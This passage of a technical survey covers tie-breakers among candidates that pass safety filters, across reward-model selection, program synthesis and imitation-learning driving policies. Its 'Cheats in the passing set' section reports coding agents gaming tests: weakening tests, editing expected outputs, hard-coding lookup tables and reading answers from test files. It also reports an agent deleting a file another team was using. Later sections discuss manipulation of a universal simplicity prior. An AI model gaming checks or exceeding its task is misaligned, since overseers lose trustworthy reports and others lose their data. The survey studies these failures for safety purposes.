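where τ sets how gentle the selection is and the cutoff c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Like a quantilizer, it excludes everything below a cutoff. Above the cutoff, a quantilizer multiplies every answer's probability by the same factor, while this method's factor grows in a straight line with the score. The largest factor depends on τ and not on n. Drawing more answers only brings the program closer to the intended distribution, so its guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows.

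The formula comes from replacing the KL penalty with one on the average density ratio itself, which gives a much larger penalty for making a rare answer thousands of times more likely.

In tests on grade-school math problems with a small language model, the benefit of best-of-n depended on the reward model. With a weak one, taking the best of 8,192 answers lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single draw, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, ordinary best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Across all the tests, many of the differences were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect that best-of-n did well because each answer was simply right or wrong, and their theory also predicts that best-of-n is nearly optimal in that setting.

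In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) defend best-of-n more generally. They point out that people usually judge answers by comparing them, so a natural goal is the *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer is better than a reference answer. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score doesn't change which answer it chooses. If the reward model orders most pairs of ordinary answers correctly, best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves the best possible win rate. A large n can still ruin the win rate, so they propose a regularized version whose performance doesn't decline as n grows.

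Win rate doesn't measure how bad a loss is, which matters for safety. An answer slightly worse than the reference and a catastrophic one each count as one loss. Sriraman and Block show that ordering pairs accurately doesn't guarantee a high average true value. Their result therefore supports using best-of-n to choose among answers of varying helpfulness, but offers little reassurance when a few passing answers could do great damage.

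### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Another approach still picks the highest-scored answer, but corrects the scores first. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) assume that a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. A large prediction error means the answer is probably unusual, so they subtract a multiple of the error from the answer's score.

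For example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer about laundry, written in tidy steps, first out of 1,000. After the correction, that answer fell to 996th. On another question, a short, correct answer in the requested format rose from 976th to first.

Yu and colleagues compared three selectors on up to 512 candidates from a three-billion-parameter model. They trained the network that detects unfamiliar answers on grade-school problems (GSM8K) alone, and also tested it on harder math (MATH-500) and on reasoning outside mathematics (BigBench-Hard). Each entry in the table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

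| Test | Reward model alone | Corrected score | Familiarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The correction prevented most of the decline on the first test. On the two harder tests, the reward model was so misleading that ignoring it worked better than correcting it. The correction doesn't lower the maximum n. It protects against answers that look unusual to the second network, but a harmful answer in a familiar style could still be selected.

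Larger versions of that network predicted the features more accurately but led to worse selections, apparently because the method needs the network to predict the features of unusual answers poorly, and the larger versions predicted those well too.

### SITAlign: helpfulness subject to a harmlessness threshold

None of these experiments includes a separate safety filter. SITAlign, from *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (El Hajj Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to the tie-breaker problem. It draws on Simon's idea of satisficing, so a chatbot should be as helpful as possible but only has to be harmless enough.

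To find a threshold, they generated answers to prompts from a safety dataset and scored them for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers scoring at least −12 to be harmless. A filter with that threshold could therefore pass a set in which almost one answer in ten is harmful, leaving many harmful answers available to a selector that favored them.

SITAlign doesn't reject individual answers, however. It builds an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it considers ten likely tokens, estimates how helpful and how harmless the finished answer would be after each one, and picks a token at random with probability proportional to

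D(token) × exp[(helpfulness + λ × harmlessness)/τ].

The method chooses the weight λ so that average harmlessness meets the threshold. If average harmlessness already meets the threshold without this weight, λ is zero and the score depends only on helpfulness.

Requiring a minimum average harmlessness score is much weaker than filtering each answer. Nine answers with a score of −8 and one with −36 average −10.8, which satisfies a threshold of −12 even though one answer has the worst possible score. The method also approximates λ to save computation, so even the average may miss the threshold. It softly maximizes helpfulness at each token, but small shifts can add up over a long answer, as they do when an agent quantilizes each decision separately. The paper's limit on the total KL divergence grows with the length of the answer.

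In the main test, El Hajj Chehade and colleagues set the threshold so that SITAlign matched or beat a baseline model on harmlessness in half of the comparisons, as judged by GPT-4. SITAlign's rate of wins and ties on helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of a rival method that maximizes a weighted sum of both goals. The rival did better on harmlessness, so SITAlign gained helpfulness partly by accepting less harmlessness, as its designers intended. In a similar test with humor in place of harmlessness, its advantage in helpfulness was about 10%.

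Comparisons with a baseline don't show how many of the answers were harmful. The researchers varied the threshold but didn't report what happens as the method is optimized more strongly for helpfulness, and they leave overoptimization to future work. One of their examples suggests that overoptimization could be a problem. When asked which tools one would need to dismember a body, a model tuned only for helpfulness suggested a saw, a knife and a shovel. For such questions, the most helpful answers are often the most harmful, so a helpfulness score would favor the answers that a harmlessness filter let through by mistake. To measure the risk, one could keep the threshold fixed, lower τ in steps, and count the harmful answers at each step.

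## Simplicity: choosing among programs that pass the same tests

Program synthesis generates a program automatically from a specification, which is often just a few example inputs and the outputs a user wants. The examples act as the filter, and usually a great many programs pass. The traditional tie-breaker is to choose the simplest program.

Suppose a user wants to extract surnames and gives two examples: "Ada Lovelace" should become "Lovelace", and "Alan Turing" should become "Turing". These three Python programs fit both.

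| Program | Characters | Output for "Grace Brewster Hopper" |
|---|---|---|
| `s.split()[1]` (take the second word) | 12 | Brewster |
| `s.split()[-1]` (take the last word) | 13 | Hopper |
| `"Turing" if "T" in s else "Lovelace"` | 36 | Lovelace |

The shortest program fails for anyone with a middle name, and it is shorter than the correct program by only one character, a minus sign. Drawing a program at random, with more weight on shorter ones, hardly helps if each extra bit halves a program's weight, which is the standard formula in the theory of simplicity. At eight bits per character, the shortest program is 256 times as likely as the correct one, so the draw picks the correct program about 0.4% of the time. A uniform draw would pick it a third of the time. Favoring shorter programs does reject the one that memorized the answers, by a wide margin.

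### FlashFill and the ten million ways to write "Mr. Roger"

FlashFill, a feature of Excel 2013, learns text transformations from examples in a spreadsheet. *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) describes a user who types "Mr. Roger" next to "Roger" and wants the same title before every other name. More than ten million FlashFill programs fit that example. Some always write the "r" in "Mr.", while others get it by putting the first letter of the name in lower case, which would turn "Simon" into "Ms. Simon".

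If a designer told the system to treat single letters as fixed, another user who turns "Mark Sipser" into "M.Sipser" would get "M.Johnson" for the next name, Louis Johnson.

FlashFill originally ranked programs with a handwritten version of Occam's razor, preferring those that joined fewer pieces of text, used simpler character classes, and located text by patterns instead of fixed positions. Singh and Gulwani replaced this with a learned score, a weighted sum of features such as how common a pattern is, how long a piece of text is, and how many pieces the program joins. They adjusted the weights so that at least one correct program would outrank every incorrect one. For training, they labeled a program correct if it fit all of a task's examples, and incorrect if it fit one example but not the rest.

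They compared the two rankings on tasks from the Excel product team and help forums, with up to five examples per task. The averages below come from ten random splits into training and test tasks, and the other rows come from one split with 123 test tasks.

| | Smallest and simplest | Learned ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of examples needed | 4.17 | 1.49 |
| Tasks learned from one example | 0 | 91 |
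| Tasks learned from at most two | 18 | 110 |
| Tasks that needed all five examples | 72 | 4 |

The result counts against only one handwritten definition of simplicity. The learned ranking still used the number of pieces, but it could weigh that against evidence about what spreadsheet users usually want. Its test tasks came from the same collection as its training tasks, so it might do worse on unfamiliar ones.

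Both rankings use hard selection, which is fairly safe here because a FlashFill program can only rearrange text, and a user who notices the wrong output "Ms. Simon" can correct it with another example.

### AlphaCode: the most common behavior

In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), Li, Choi and colleagues had AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, write up to a million programs per problem and discard those that failed the example tests in the problem statement. This removed more than 99% of the programs but could still leave thousands. The system could submit only ten, and it did not use a simplicity score to choose them.

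To choose the ten, AlphaCode used a second model to generate new test inputs. It ran the surviving programs on these inputs and grouped those that gave identical outputs. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group. The correct outputs were unknown, but grouping doesn't require them. Li and colleagues suggest that large groups do well because correct programs tend to behave more alike than incorrect ones, which can be wrong in many ways.

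With a million samples from a one-billion-parameter model, grouping solved 28.4% of problems, compared with 24.2% for random picks from the passing set. With a thousand samples, grouping made no difference. Both methods solved far fewer problems than the system could have with unlimited submissions.

Suppose 1,000 programs pass the tests, and a system may submit only one. If 400 are correct and behave identically, 300 share one misreading of the problem, and 300 are wrong in different ways, a random pick is correct 40% of the time. A pick from the largest group of programs that behave identically is always correct, but it would always be wrong if 450 programs shared the misreading.

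Taking the largest group is hard selection, but its effect depends on how much the candidates agree. The largest group's behavior becomes 2.5 times as likely to be chosen as under a random draw if 40% of the passing set shares it, and 50 times as likely if only 2% does. A rare harmful program can therefore be chosen only if the rest of the passing set is split into many small groups.

### Selecting among passing programs since 2025

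Later systems mostly followed AlphaCode's example and looked for agreement among candidates. On SWE-bench, a common benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, a system generates many candidate patches and submits one. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) found that several systems made the final choice by majority vote.

*Co-PatcheR* (2025) compared three tie-breakers using the same 60 candidate patches per bug and the same test results. A majority vote among the patches still tied after testing solved 46.0% of the bugs. Asking the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rank the tied patches solved 45.0%, but the difference is too small to mean much. A model trained to score patches solved only 36.4%, even though learned ranking had done very well in FlashFill. The comparison didn't include choosing the shortest patch.

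The selector in *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) uses simplicity only as a last resort. It first finds the most common fix. Among patches containing that fix, it prefers those that also add a test, and then those that leave the fewest lines of code. The remaining patches all make the same repair, so preferring the shortest can do little harm.

*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) combines the filter and the vote in one formula. It addresses puzzles from ARC, a benchmark in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of colored grids. Each possible answer gets a weight of

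number of votes + 1,000 × average accuracy on the training examples.

An answer loses 333 votes if its programs fail one example in three, so the vote mainly decides between answers whose programs fit the examples about equally well.

Other systems gather new evidence to break the tie. *AdverMCTS* (2026) ranks programs by the public tests, then breaks ties with tests generated to expose mistakes. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *ExPairT-LLM*, run a tournament in which a language model compares two programs at a time. On four collections of programming tasks, the tournament's success rate was on average 13.0% higher than the best earlier selector's.

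New tests help only if they separate right programs from wrong ones. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) measured this limit with up to 500 candidates per task. On four benchmarks, even the best possible use of the generated tests left accuracy between 5.4 and 18.6 percentage points below the share of tasks with a correct candidate. In those cases, right and wrong programs often gave the same results on every test, so no rule using only those results could tell them apart. A length score could break such a tie, but it would help only if the shorter program was more likely to be right.

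### Cheats in the passing set

Some wrong programs pass their tests by accident. Li and colleagues found that on existing programming benchmarks, 30% to 60% of the solutions that passed every test were wrong. Adding generated tests and dropping poorly tested problems reduced the share to 4% on their benchmark. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) identified patches that passed the benchmark's tests but behaved differently from the developers' fix. On average, 82.7% of these patches also passed every test the developers had written.

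Other programs pass because the agents that wrote them cheated. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes coding agents that weaken the tests or change the expected outputs, and others that write code specifically for the inputs in the visible tests. In *SpecBench* (2026), agents built large programs such as a SQL database. Every model could get top marks on the visible tests, which checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests combined the features, and the gap between visible and hidden scores grew as the tasks became more complex. Some agents had stored the visible tests' answers in lookup tables.

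Current models cheat at very different rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that the safety-testing company launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide, and the scenarios cover ordinary agent tasks as well as programming. In one, an agent asked to free up space deleted a file that another team was still using.

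These are shares of all runs, and the share among passing runs can be much higher. Suppose an agent cheats in 8% of runs and every cheat passes. If half of its honest attempts pass, cheats make up 15% of passing runs. On a harder task, where only 5% of honest attempts pass, cheats make up 63%. Even if the agent cheated in only 0.8% of runs on that harder task, cheats would make up 14% of passing runs.

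For this reason, *Countdown-Code* (2026) counts cheats only among solutions that pass the visible tests. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) does the same for 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark and finds cheating in 37.1% of passes. In those passes, the models had searched the web for published solutions or read the answers from files in the test system.

Grouping by behavior doesn't reliably remove cheats either. Lookup tables that return nothing for new inputs all behave the same on those inputs, so they could form the largest group. Whether a preference for simplicity removes them depends on how the designer defines simplicity.

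### Length, time and steps

*Description length* is the number of characters or bits in a program. For example, a correct Python test for prime numbers is `n>1 and all(n%d for d in range(2,n))`, which has 36 characters. If the tests include only the first eleven primes and any number of non-primes, a program that just lists those primes also passes, with 34 characters. Adding the twelfth prime, 37, to the tests lengthens the list program to 37 characters, so the correct program is then shorter.

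Each new test can make a lookup table longer, while a program that does the task stays the same length. Preferring short programs therefore discourages memorization when there are many tests and the task is simple. But if the task is a database that takes hundreds of thousands of characters of code, a table of a few hundred answers would almost certainly be shorter.

Choosing by *running time* favors the cheating program even more. To test whether 9,973 is prime, the honest program does 9,971 divisions, while the cheating program compares the number with a list of eleven others and wrongly reports that it isn't prime.

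The *number of steps* depends on what counts as a step. "Call the library's prime test" is one step, and so is "hire a contractor to build the house."

All three measures depend on the programming language. In a language with the built-in commands `last(s)` and `word(s,2)`, the correct surname program would be shorter than the faulty one. Built-in commands can change running times too. By a standard theorem, the shortest descriptions of the same thing in two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That constant matters little when programs are very long, but if the translator is 1,000 characters long, the theorem doesn't help in choosing between a program of 12 characters and one of 13.

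Plans written in ordinary English have the same problem. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) counts the tokens in each written hypothesis, then rescales the counts so that the shortest scores 1 and the longest 0. Hypotheses of 20, 40 and 60 tokens score 1, 0.5 and 0. Adding an irrelevant fourth hypothesis of 1,020 tokens changes those scores to 1, 0.98 and 0.96, which almost removes the preference for simplicity among the original three.

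### Less room for hidden machinery

The safety argument for short plans is that they have less room for anything the task doesn't require, and a person can check them more thoroughly. A program that sorts a list and also sends out passwords on a certain date needs extra code to check the date and send the passwords. The same program without that code passes the same tests and is shorter, so hard selection by length would pick it. This works only if the clean version is among the candidates.

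There are also few short programs, so it is less likely that one of them is wrong and passes by luck. Fewer than 2^(L+1) programs have at most L bits. If the tests are random samples of real use, the chance that any program of that length passes m tests while failing on more than a fraction ε of inputs is at most

2^(L+1) × (1 − ε)^m.

For programs of up to 12 characters, or 96 bits, about 1,400 tests bring this below 1% for ε = 0.05. Two examples guarantee nothing, as the surname case showed. Ruling out programs that fail on more than one input in a million would take about 72 million tests, so the guarantee covers common mistakes much better than rare disasters.

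*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) found some evidence that shorter programs generalize better. The researchers had a language model write programs to predict how people and simulated agents would behave. In two test environments, higher accuracy correlated with shorter programs, even though the method didn't score programs on length.

However, *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) looked for programs that would reproduce people's wrong answers to ARC puzzles, and many were shorter than the program for the true rule. In one puzzle, the solver had to find which of eight rotations and reflections fit some scattered colored cells. A shorter program reproduced a wrong answer by always applying the same transformation.

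### Short plans that borrow a powerful optimizer

A short plan can do a great deal if it delegates the work. "Ask the most capable AI available to maximize profit, and do what it recommends" is one sentence long, and the length score doesn't count the complexity of the AI. A satisficer can similarly replace itself with a maximizer, but a simplicity score would favor this kind of plan rather than just allow it.

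Counting the length of everything a plan uses closes part of this gap. A plan's length would then include the AI's code and its billions of learned parameters, but a search program can be very short. A chess program that examines every possible continuation to the end of the game needs little more than the rules and a loop. With unlimited computing time it would play perfectly, and it would be far shorter than a practical program full of chess knowledge. A planner that scores every action and keeps the best one is just as short, if it already has a model of the world to search in.

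A time limit rules out the exhaustive chess player but can favor a lookup table of stored answers, while minimizing length can favor a powerful optimizer. A designer can combine the two measures, though the right balance depends on which kind of failure is more likely among the candidates. Neither measure accounts for what a plan does to the world, so both could favor "delete everything" as a short, quick way to free up disk space.

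### Could someone manipulate a universal simplicity prior?

The *universal prior*, or Solomonoff prior, extends the preference for short programs to every program a computer could run. A simple version gives each program a weight of 2^(−length in bits). To predict what comes next in a stream of data, one keeps the programs that have reproduced the data so far and, for each possible continuation, adds up the weights of the programs that output it. The past data serve as the filter, and the weights favor shorter programs among those that pass, without choosing only one.

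The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that outsiders could manipulate these predictions, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* works through the argument with examples. A short program can simulate an entire universe if the universe has simple laws. Intelligent beings in some of these universes might realize that someone elsewhere was using the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then display a copy of that person's data in an easily located part of their own universe. They would keep the copy accurate until a decision they cared about, and then change it to influence that decision. The program that simulates their universe and reads the display fits all past data, so it passes the filter.

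The manipulated program's influence depends on its length compared with that of the honest program. The honest program has to specify the laws of our universe and where in it the data come from. The beings can concentrate on data that feed important decisions and ignore the rest, which gives those data a larger share of their program's weight. If one location in 2⁵⁰ matters, this gives them an advantage of up to 50 bits. But their program also has to specify the laws of their own universe and the location of the display. If the manipulated program has a net advantage of 10 bits, it has 1,024 times the weight of the honest one, while a net disadvantage of 20 bits leaves it with about a millionth.

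The treacherous hypothesis was longer than the honest one for Cohen and colleagues' ideal imitator, but Christiano's argument gives a reason the treacherous one might be shorter.

Skeptics doubt that intelligence is simple enough for this to work, because the best-known formal definition of an ideal intelligence is impossible to compute and the human brain is complex. But the program would only have to describe the laws of a universe in which brains could evolve, not the brains themselves. The laws of physics in our own universe are far shorter than a description of everyone alive.

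The amount of computation required is a better practical objection. Nobody can run the universal prior, and if a selector allows each program an hour of computing time, no program will simulate a universe. A mild penalty for slowness gives less protection than a strict limit. If each doubling of running time adds one bit to the penalty, a program that takes 10¹⁰⁰ steps is penalized by only 332 bits, and an honest program that predicts by simulating our own physics receives a similar penalty.

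Another reply is that a decision maker can defeat the manipulation by resolving to act as though no one is simulating them. That might work for an agent that reasons about its hypotheses one at a time. A predictor that only adds up weights would need a way to recognize and discount the manipulated programs, which are indistinguishable from honest ones until their predictions diverge.

The argument also depends on guesses about what such beings would want, whether they could find the right decisions to influence, and whether rival groups would push in different directions. It explains how the shortest passing program could be hostile, but includes no estimate of how many bits separate that program from the honest one, and that number determines who controls the prediction.

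## Resemblance to human demonstrations: a driving policy with a safety layer

A self-driving car can usually choose among many accelerations and steering angles that won't cause a crash. Driving the way people do is a more natural tie-breaker than simplicity, which hardly helps because one steering angle is about as simple as another. A designer can learn how people drive from recordings of human drivers, called *demonstrations*.

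### Three kinds of resemblance

A car can imitate human driving by sampling actions from a model of human behavior. The simplest way to build such a model is *behavioral cloning*, which trains a network to predict the recorded action from the recorded situation. The car draws an action from the model and draws again whenever the filter rejects one. The passing actions keep their relative probabilities, so the filter is the only thing that alters the model's choices.

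Another way to break the tie is to choose the safe action closest to a demonstrated one. This is hard selection with distance as the score. In practice, controllers usually measure distance from an action that a learned policy proposes, so the chosen action can still vary with the proposal.

A third way uses a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell human behavior from imitations. In *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), a policy earns reward for behavior that the discriminator mistakes for human, while the discriminator keeps learning to catch it. The finished policy is a model to sample from, as in the first method. But a car could also score every safe action with the discriminator and take the winner, which is hard selection and can give odd results. An ideal discriminator's score for an action is

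human probability / (human probability + imitator's probability).

Suppose people and the imitator both brake gently 60% of the time, so gentle braking scores 0.5. If people flash their headlights 1% of the time and the imitator only 0.1%, flashing scores 0.91. A car choosing the highest-scoring action would flash its headlights every time, because the score is highest for what the imitator does too rarely compared with people, not for what people usually do. The next section covers another measure of resemblance, the probability a model gives to a plan.

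*Symphony* (Igl, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses a discriminator more gently to create realistic traffic for testing Waymo's self-driving cars. It runs 16 versions of a scene in parallel. Every two seconds, it drops the eight that the discriminator scores as least human and duplicates the rest. Each round can at most double the probability of a sequence of actions, so five rounds can make it up to 32 times as likely. This pruning made the traffic more realistic but less varied, because the behavior that was easiest to imitate tended to take over. To restore variety, *Symphony* draws each driver's route from a model of human routes before the pruning begins.

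### Always exactly two seconds

Suppose human drivers follow the car in front at a gap of 1.5 seconds, and a filter requires at least 2. The safe gap closest to the human one is exactly 2 seconds, so the car picks that every time. With any filter, whenever the human action fails, the nearest safe action lies on the filter's boundary. If it had safe actions all around it, one of them would be closer to the human action.

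An error in the threshold matters most there. Suppose the road is wet and the gap should be 2.1 seconds. Suppose human gaps are normally distributed with a mean of 1.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, so about 5% of them pass the filter.

| How the car picks a gap | Average gap | Chance that it is below 2.1 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a human gap, then move it to the nearest safe one | 2.01 s | 98% |
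| Draw human gaps until one passes | 2.12 s | 52% |
| Draw evenly between 2 and 4 seconds | 3.00 s | 5% |

The nearest-action rule is almost always wrong here, but only by a tenth of a second, or 3 meters at 30 meters per second. The even draw is rarely wrong, but it doesn't drive much like a person. A simple remedy is to add a margin to the filter. If the filter requires 2.2 seconds instead of 2, the nearest-action rule picks 2.2, which is safe as long as the original threshold was too low by no more than 0.2 seconds.

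A car can also get stuck on the boundary of the safe region. If the controller steers straight at an obstacle and the filter cancels any movement toward it, there may be no sideways movement left to take the car around it. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) shows simulated systems stopping on this boundary in this way. In those examples, further training of the controller removed the points where the systems had become stuck.

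The nearest safe action can also be far from the proposed one. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes a test on a real car in which a filter changed a human driver's steering by up to 0.6 radians (about 34 degrees) as the car approached the edge of the track.

### How the safety layer redirects actions

*Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) presents a highway driving policy built around a variant of the nearest-action rule. At each step, a learned policy proposes accelerations along and across the road. The program divides the possible combinations of these two accelerations into a grid of about 100 boxes and looks for boxes in which every action is safe. An action counts as safe if the car could still avoid a collision by emergency braking or swerving, whatever the vehicles ahead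 did within assumed limits on their speed and acceleration.

A box contains infinitely many actions, so the program can't test them all. One version tests the center. If the center action has safety margin m, and the margin changes by at most γ per unit of acceleration, then every action within m/γ of the center is safe. The other version tests the corners, which is enough if the car's motion follows linear equations and the safety cost is convex. Highway driving met the first version's conditions but only roughly met the second's.

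The *safety layer* leaves a proposal unchanged if it falls in a safe box. Otherwise it moves the proposal to the nearest safe box, at the same relative position it had in its original box. This spreads the redirected actions over a whole box instead of concentrating them on the boundary. With boxes a quarter of a second wide, the chance of a gap below 2.1 seconds in the example above would fall from 98% to about 40%.

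Geiger and Straehle chose this design mainly because their training method needs a probability density for each final action. The program computes it by adding the densities of all proposals that lead to that action. A rule that sent 95% of proposals to a single point would have no such density.

If the program finds no safe box, the car performs a fallback maneuver it stored at the previous step. A car that starts with at least one safe action therefore stays safe for the whole planned period, as long as the other vehicles stay within the assumed limits.

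The paper also describes a layer that moves a rejected proposal to a randomly chosen safe box, with each box's probability proportional to how often the policy would choose it. With very small boxes, this amounts to drawing from the policy until an action passes. The highway experiment used only the nearest-box version.

### Why training with the layer matters

Training an imitator without the safety layer and adding the layer afterwards takes less computation, but Geiger and Straehle proved that it can make the imitation much worse. Let T be the number of steps and C the highest possible cost of a step. Let ε be the *total variation distance* between the imitator and the demonstrator, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in how often each combination of situation and action occurs.

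If the imitator trains with the safety layer and ends up within ε of the demonstrator, their total costs differ by at most 2εTC. If it gets within ε without the layer and the designer then adds one, the difference can be as large as a constant times min(εT², T) × C. It can't exceed (4ε/ν) × T²C, where ν is the share of time the demonstrator spends in its least-visited situation. Doubling T, the length of the drive, therefore doubles the limit in the first case but can quadruple the difference in the second, until the car is off course most of the time.

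The proof uses a car that should stay at a constant distance behind another. At each step, the imitator speeds up by mistake with a small probability δ. Without the layer, it gets dangerously close, then drops back, as it learned to do in training. With the layer, it pulls onto the side strip after the mistake, because that is the only safe action. The imitator never visited the side strip in training, so it hasn't learned how to leave and stays there.

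With δ = 0.001, the car without a safety layer is out of position for an average of about 0.3 of 100 steps, and 0.6 of 200. With the added layer, the averages are 4.9 and 18.8. The car is safe on the side strip, but it is no longer driving as a person would.

The comparison assumes that both imitators get equally close to the demonstrator in training. The layer might make this harder, and Geiger and Straehle acknowledge that it can further destabilize an already unstable training method.

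### The highway experiment

They tested the method on about 1,500 vehicle trajectories that drones recorded over a highway, setting 300 aside for the final test. In each test, the imitator replaced one driver while the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. They left out vehicles behind the imitator and situations that were unsafe from the start.

The table gives the imitator's average distance from the human driver's position over four seconds, its distance at the end, and how often it crashed or left the road. The first number in each cell is for a simple (Gaussian) proposal policy, and the second is for a more flexible one that can represent several distinct options.

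| Method | Average error | Final error | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL without a layer | 0.47 / 0.44 | 1.32 / 1.22 | 13% / 11% |
| GAIL with a penalty for collisions | 0.48 / 0.53 | 1.35 / 1.50 | 22% / 11% |
| Layer added after training | 0.60 / 0.59 | 1.78 / 1.72 | 0% / 0% |
| Layer used in training, center test | 0.60 / 0.57 | 1.77 / 1.68 | 0% / 0% |
| Layer used in training, corner test | 0.59 / 0.58 | 1.70 / 1.69 | 0% / 0% |

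The imitation policies without a safety layer matched the human drivers most closely, but they crashed or left the road in more than one run in ten. Adding the layer prevented this but increased the average error by roughly a quarter to a third. Training with the layer was only slightly better than adding it afterward. The theorem describes a worst case over long drives, whereas a car has little time to get stranded in four seconds.

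A method that crashed in 1% of drives would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect record over 300 test drives. The proof is stronger evidence of safety, but it depends on the assumed limits on other drivers. The grid would be impractical for machines with many joints. With ten divisions per dimension, two accelerations need 100 boxes, and seven robot joints would need ten million.

### Small errors in continuous actions

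The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, but a steering angle can take any value. If a person always steers at 0.1000 radians and an imitator at 0.1001, the total variation distance between them is 1, the maximum, though the angles are nearly identical. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, therefore measured the distance between the actions instead.

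They proved that the imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the demonstrator acts smoothly and predictably and the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out by themselves. An error that grew by 5% per step, for example, would be about 130 times as large after 100 steps and 17,000 times as large after 200.

The proof uses two systems that the imitator can't distinguish using the demonstrations. Responses that copy the demonstrator well in one system make the other unstable. Doing nothing would keep both stable but would be a poor imitation.

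The result covers imitators that learn only from recordings and respond smoothly to the current situation, with at most a fixed amount of random noise. It does not apply to GAIL, which practices in a simulator. Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways to avoid exponential error growth without practice, such as using more varied demonstrations or predicting a *chunk* of several actions and carrying them out before observing the situation again. If the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential error growth in every case.

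For stable systems, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that with long enough chunks, the error doesn't grow with the length of the task. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) found that chunks often aren't necessary. On 90 simulated robot tasks, policies that chose one action at a time from an observation several steps old did at least as well as chunked policies. A safety filter complicates both methods because after it changes an action, the next few actions are still based on what the robot saw before the change.

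### Training a racing car to need less correction

In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) used a nearest-action filter to help train a network to race a simulated car. The network learned by copying an expert, which was an optimizing controller, not a person. After each imitation step, up to eight more training steps moved the network's actions toward the nearest ones that the filter certified as safe. In the final test, the network drove without a filter. A violation meant that the car left the track limits or pointed more than 90 degrees away from the track's direction.

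| Driver | Episodes with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 26% | 5.171 s |
| Expert with the filter | 0% | 5.219 s |
| Copy of the expert | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Copy of the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Copy trained with the best-tuned safety penalty | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Copy trained with alternating safety steps | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

Copying only safe actions wasn't enough, because small errors still took the car into situations where it made mistakes. The safety steps helped mostly by changing which situations the car encountered during training, so that the expert could show it what to do in them. Cao and Borrelli trained a new policy from scratch simply to copy the expert, using data from one run with the safety steps, and it had violations in 3.6% of episodes. Another such policy, trained on data from a run without safety steps, had violations in 31%. Cao and Borrelli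 still recommend a filter as a fallback, because their guarantees cover only the situations seen in training.

### Familiar is not the same as safe

Sampling from human behavior reproduces any ordinary human mistake that the filter misses. Suppose people roll through one stop sign in five, and the filter checks only for collisions. A car that samples from human behavior will roll through stop signs about as often. The filter's designers may have the same habit, which makes them less likely to check for it.

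Imitation is least reliable where people have provided no examples, so one option is to keep the robot in familiar situations. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, defined a region where a robot arm's camera can see its goal and the view resembles the demonstrations. Near the edge of this region, a controller makes the smallest change to the robot's movement that keeps it inside, so resemblance serves as a filter and the size of the change breaks the tie. In 100 simulated attempts at lifting an object, the controller raised one policy's success rate from 70% to 99%. On a real robot in an uncluttered scene, success rates rose from between 55% and 70% to about 85%.

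In *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a discriminator to also mark the safe region. It learns to assign each situation a number, positive for the expert's situations and negative for the learner's, and penalizes movements that lower the number too quickly when it is near zero. In 20 trials on a real wheeled robot, ordinary GAIL collided 10 times and never reached its goal. With the new discriminator, it never collided but reached the goal only once. A version that also planned ahead never collided and succeeded 13 times.

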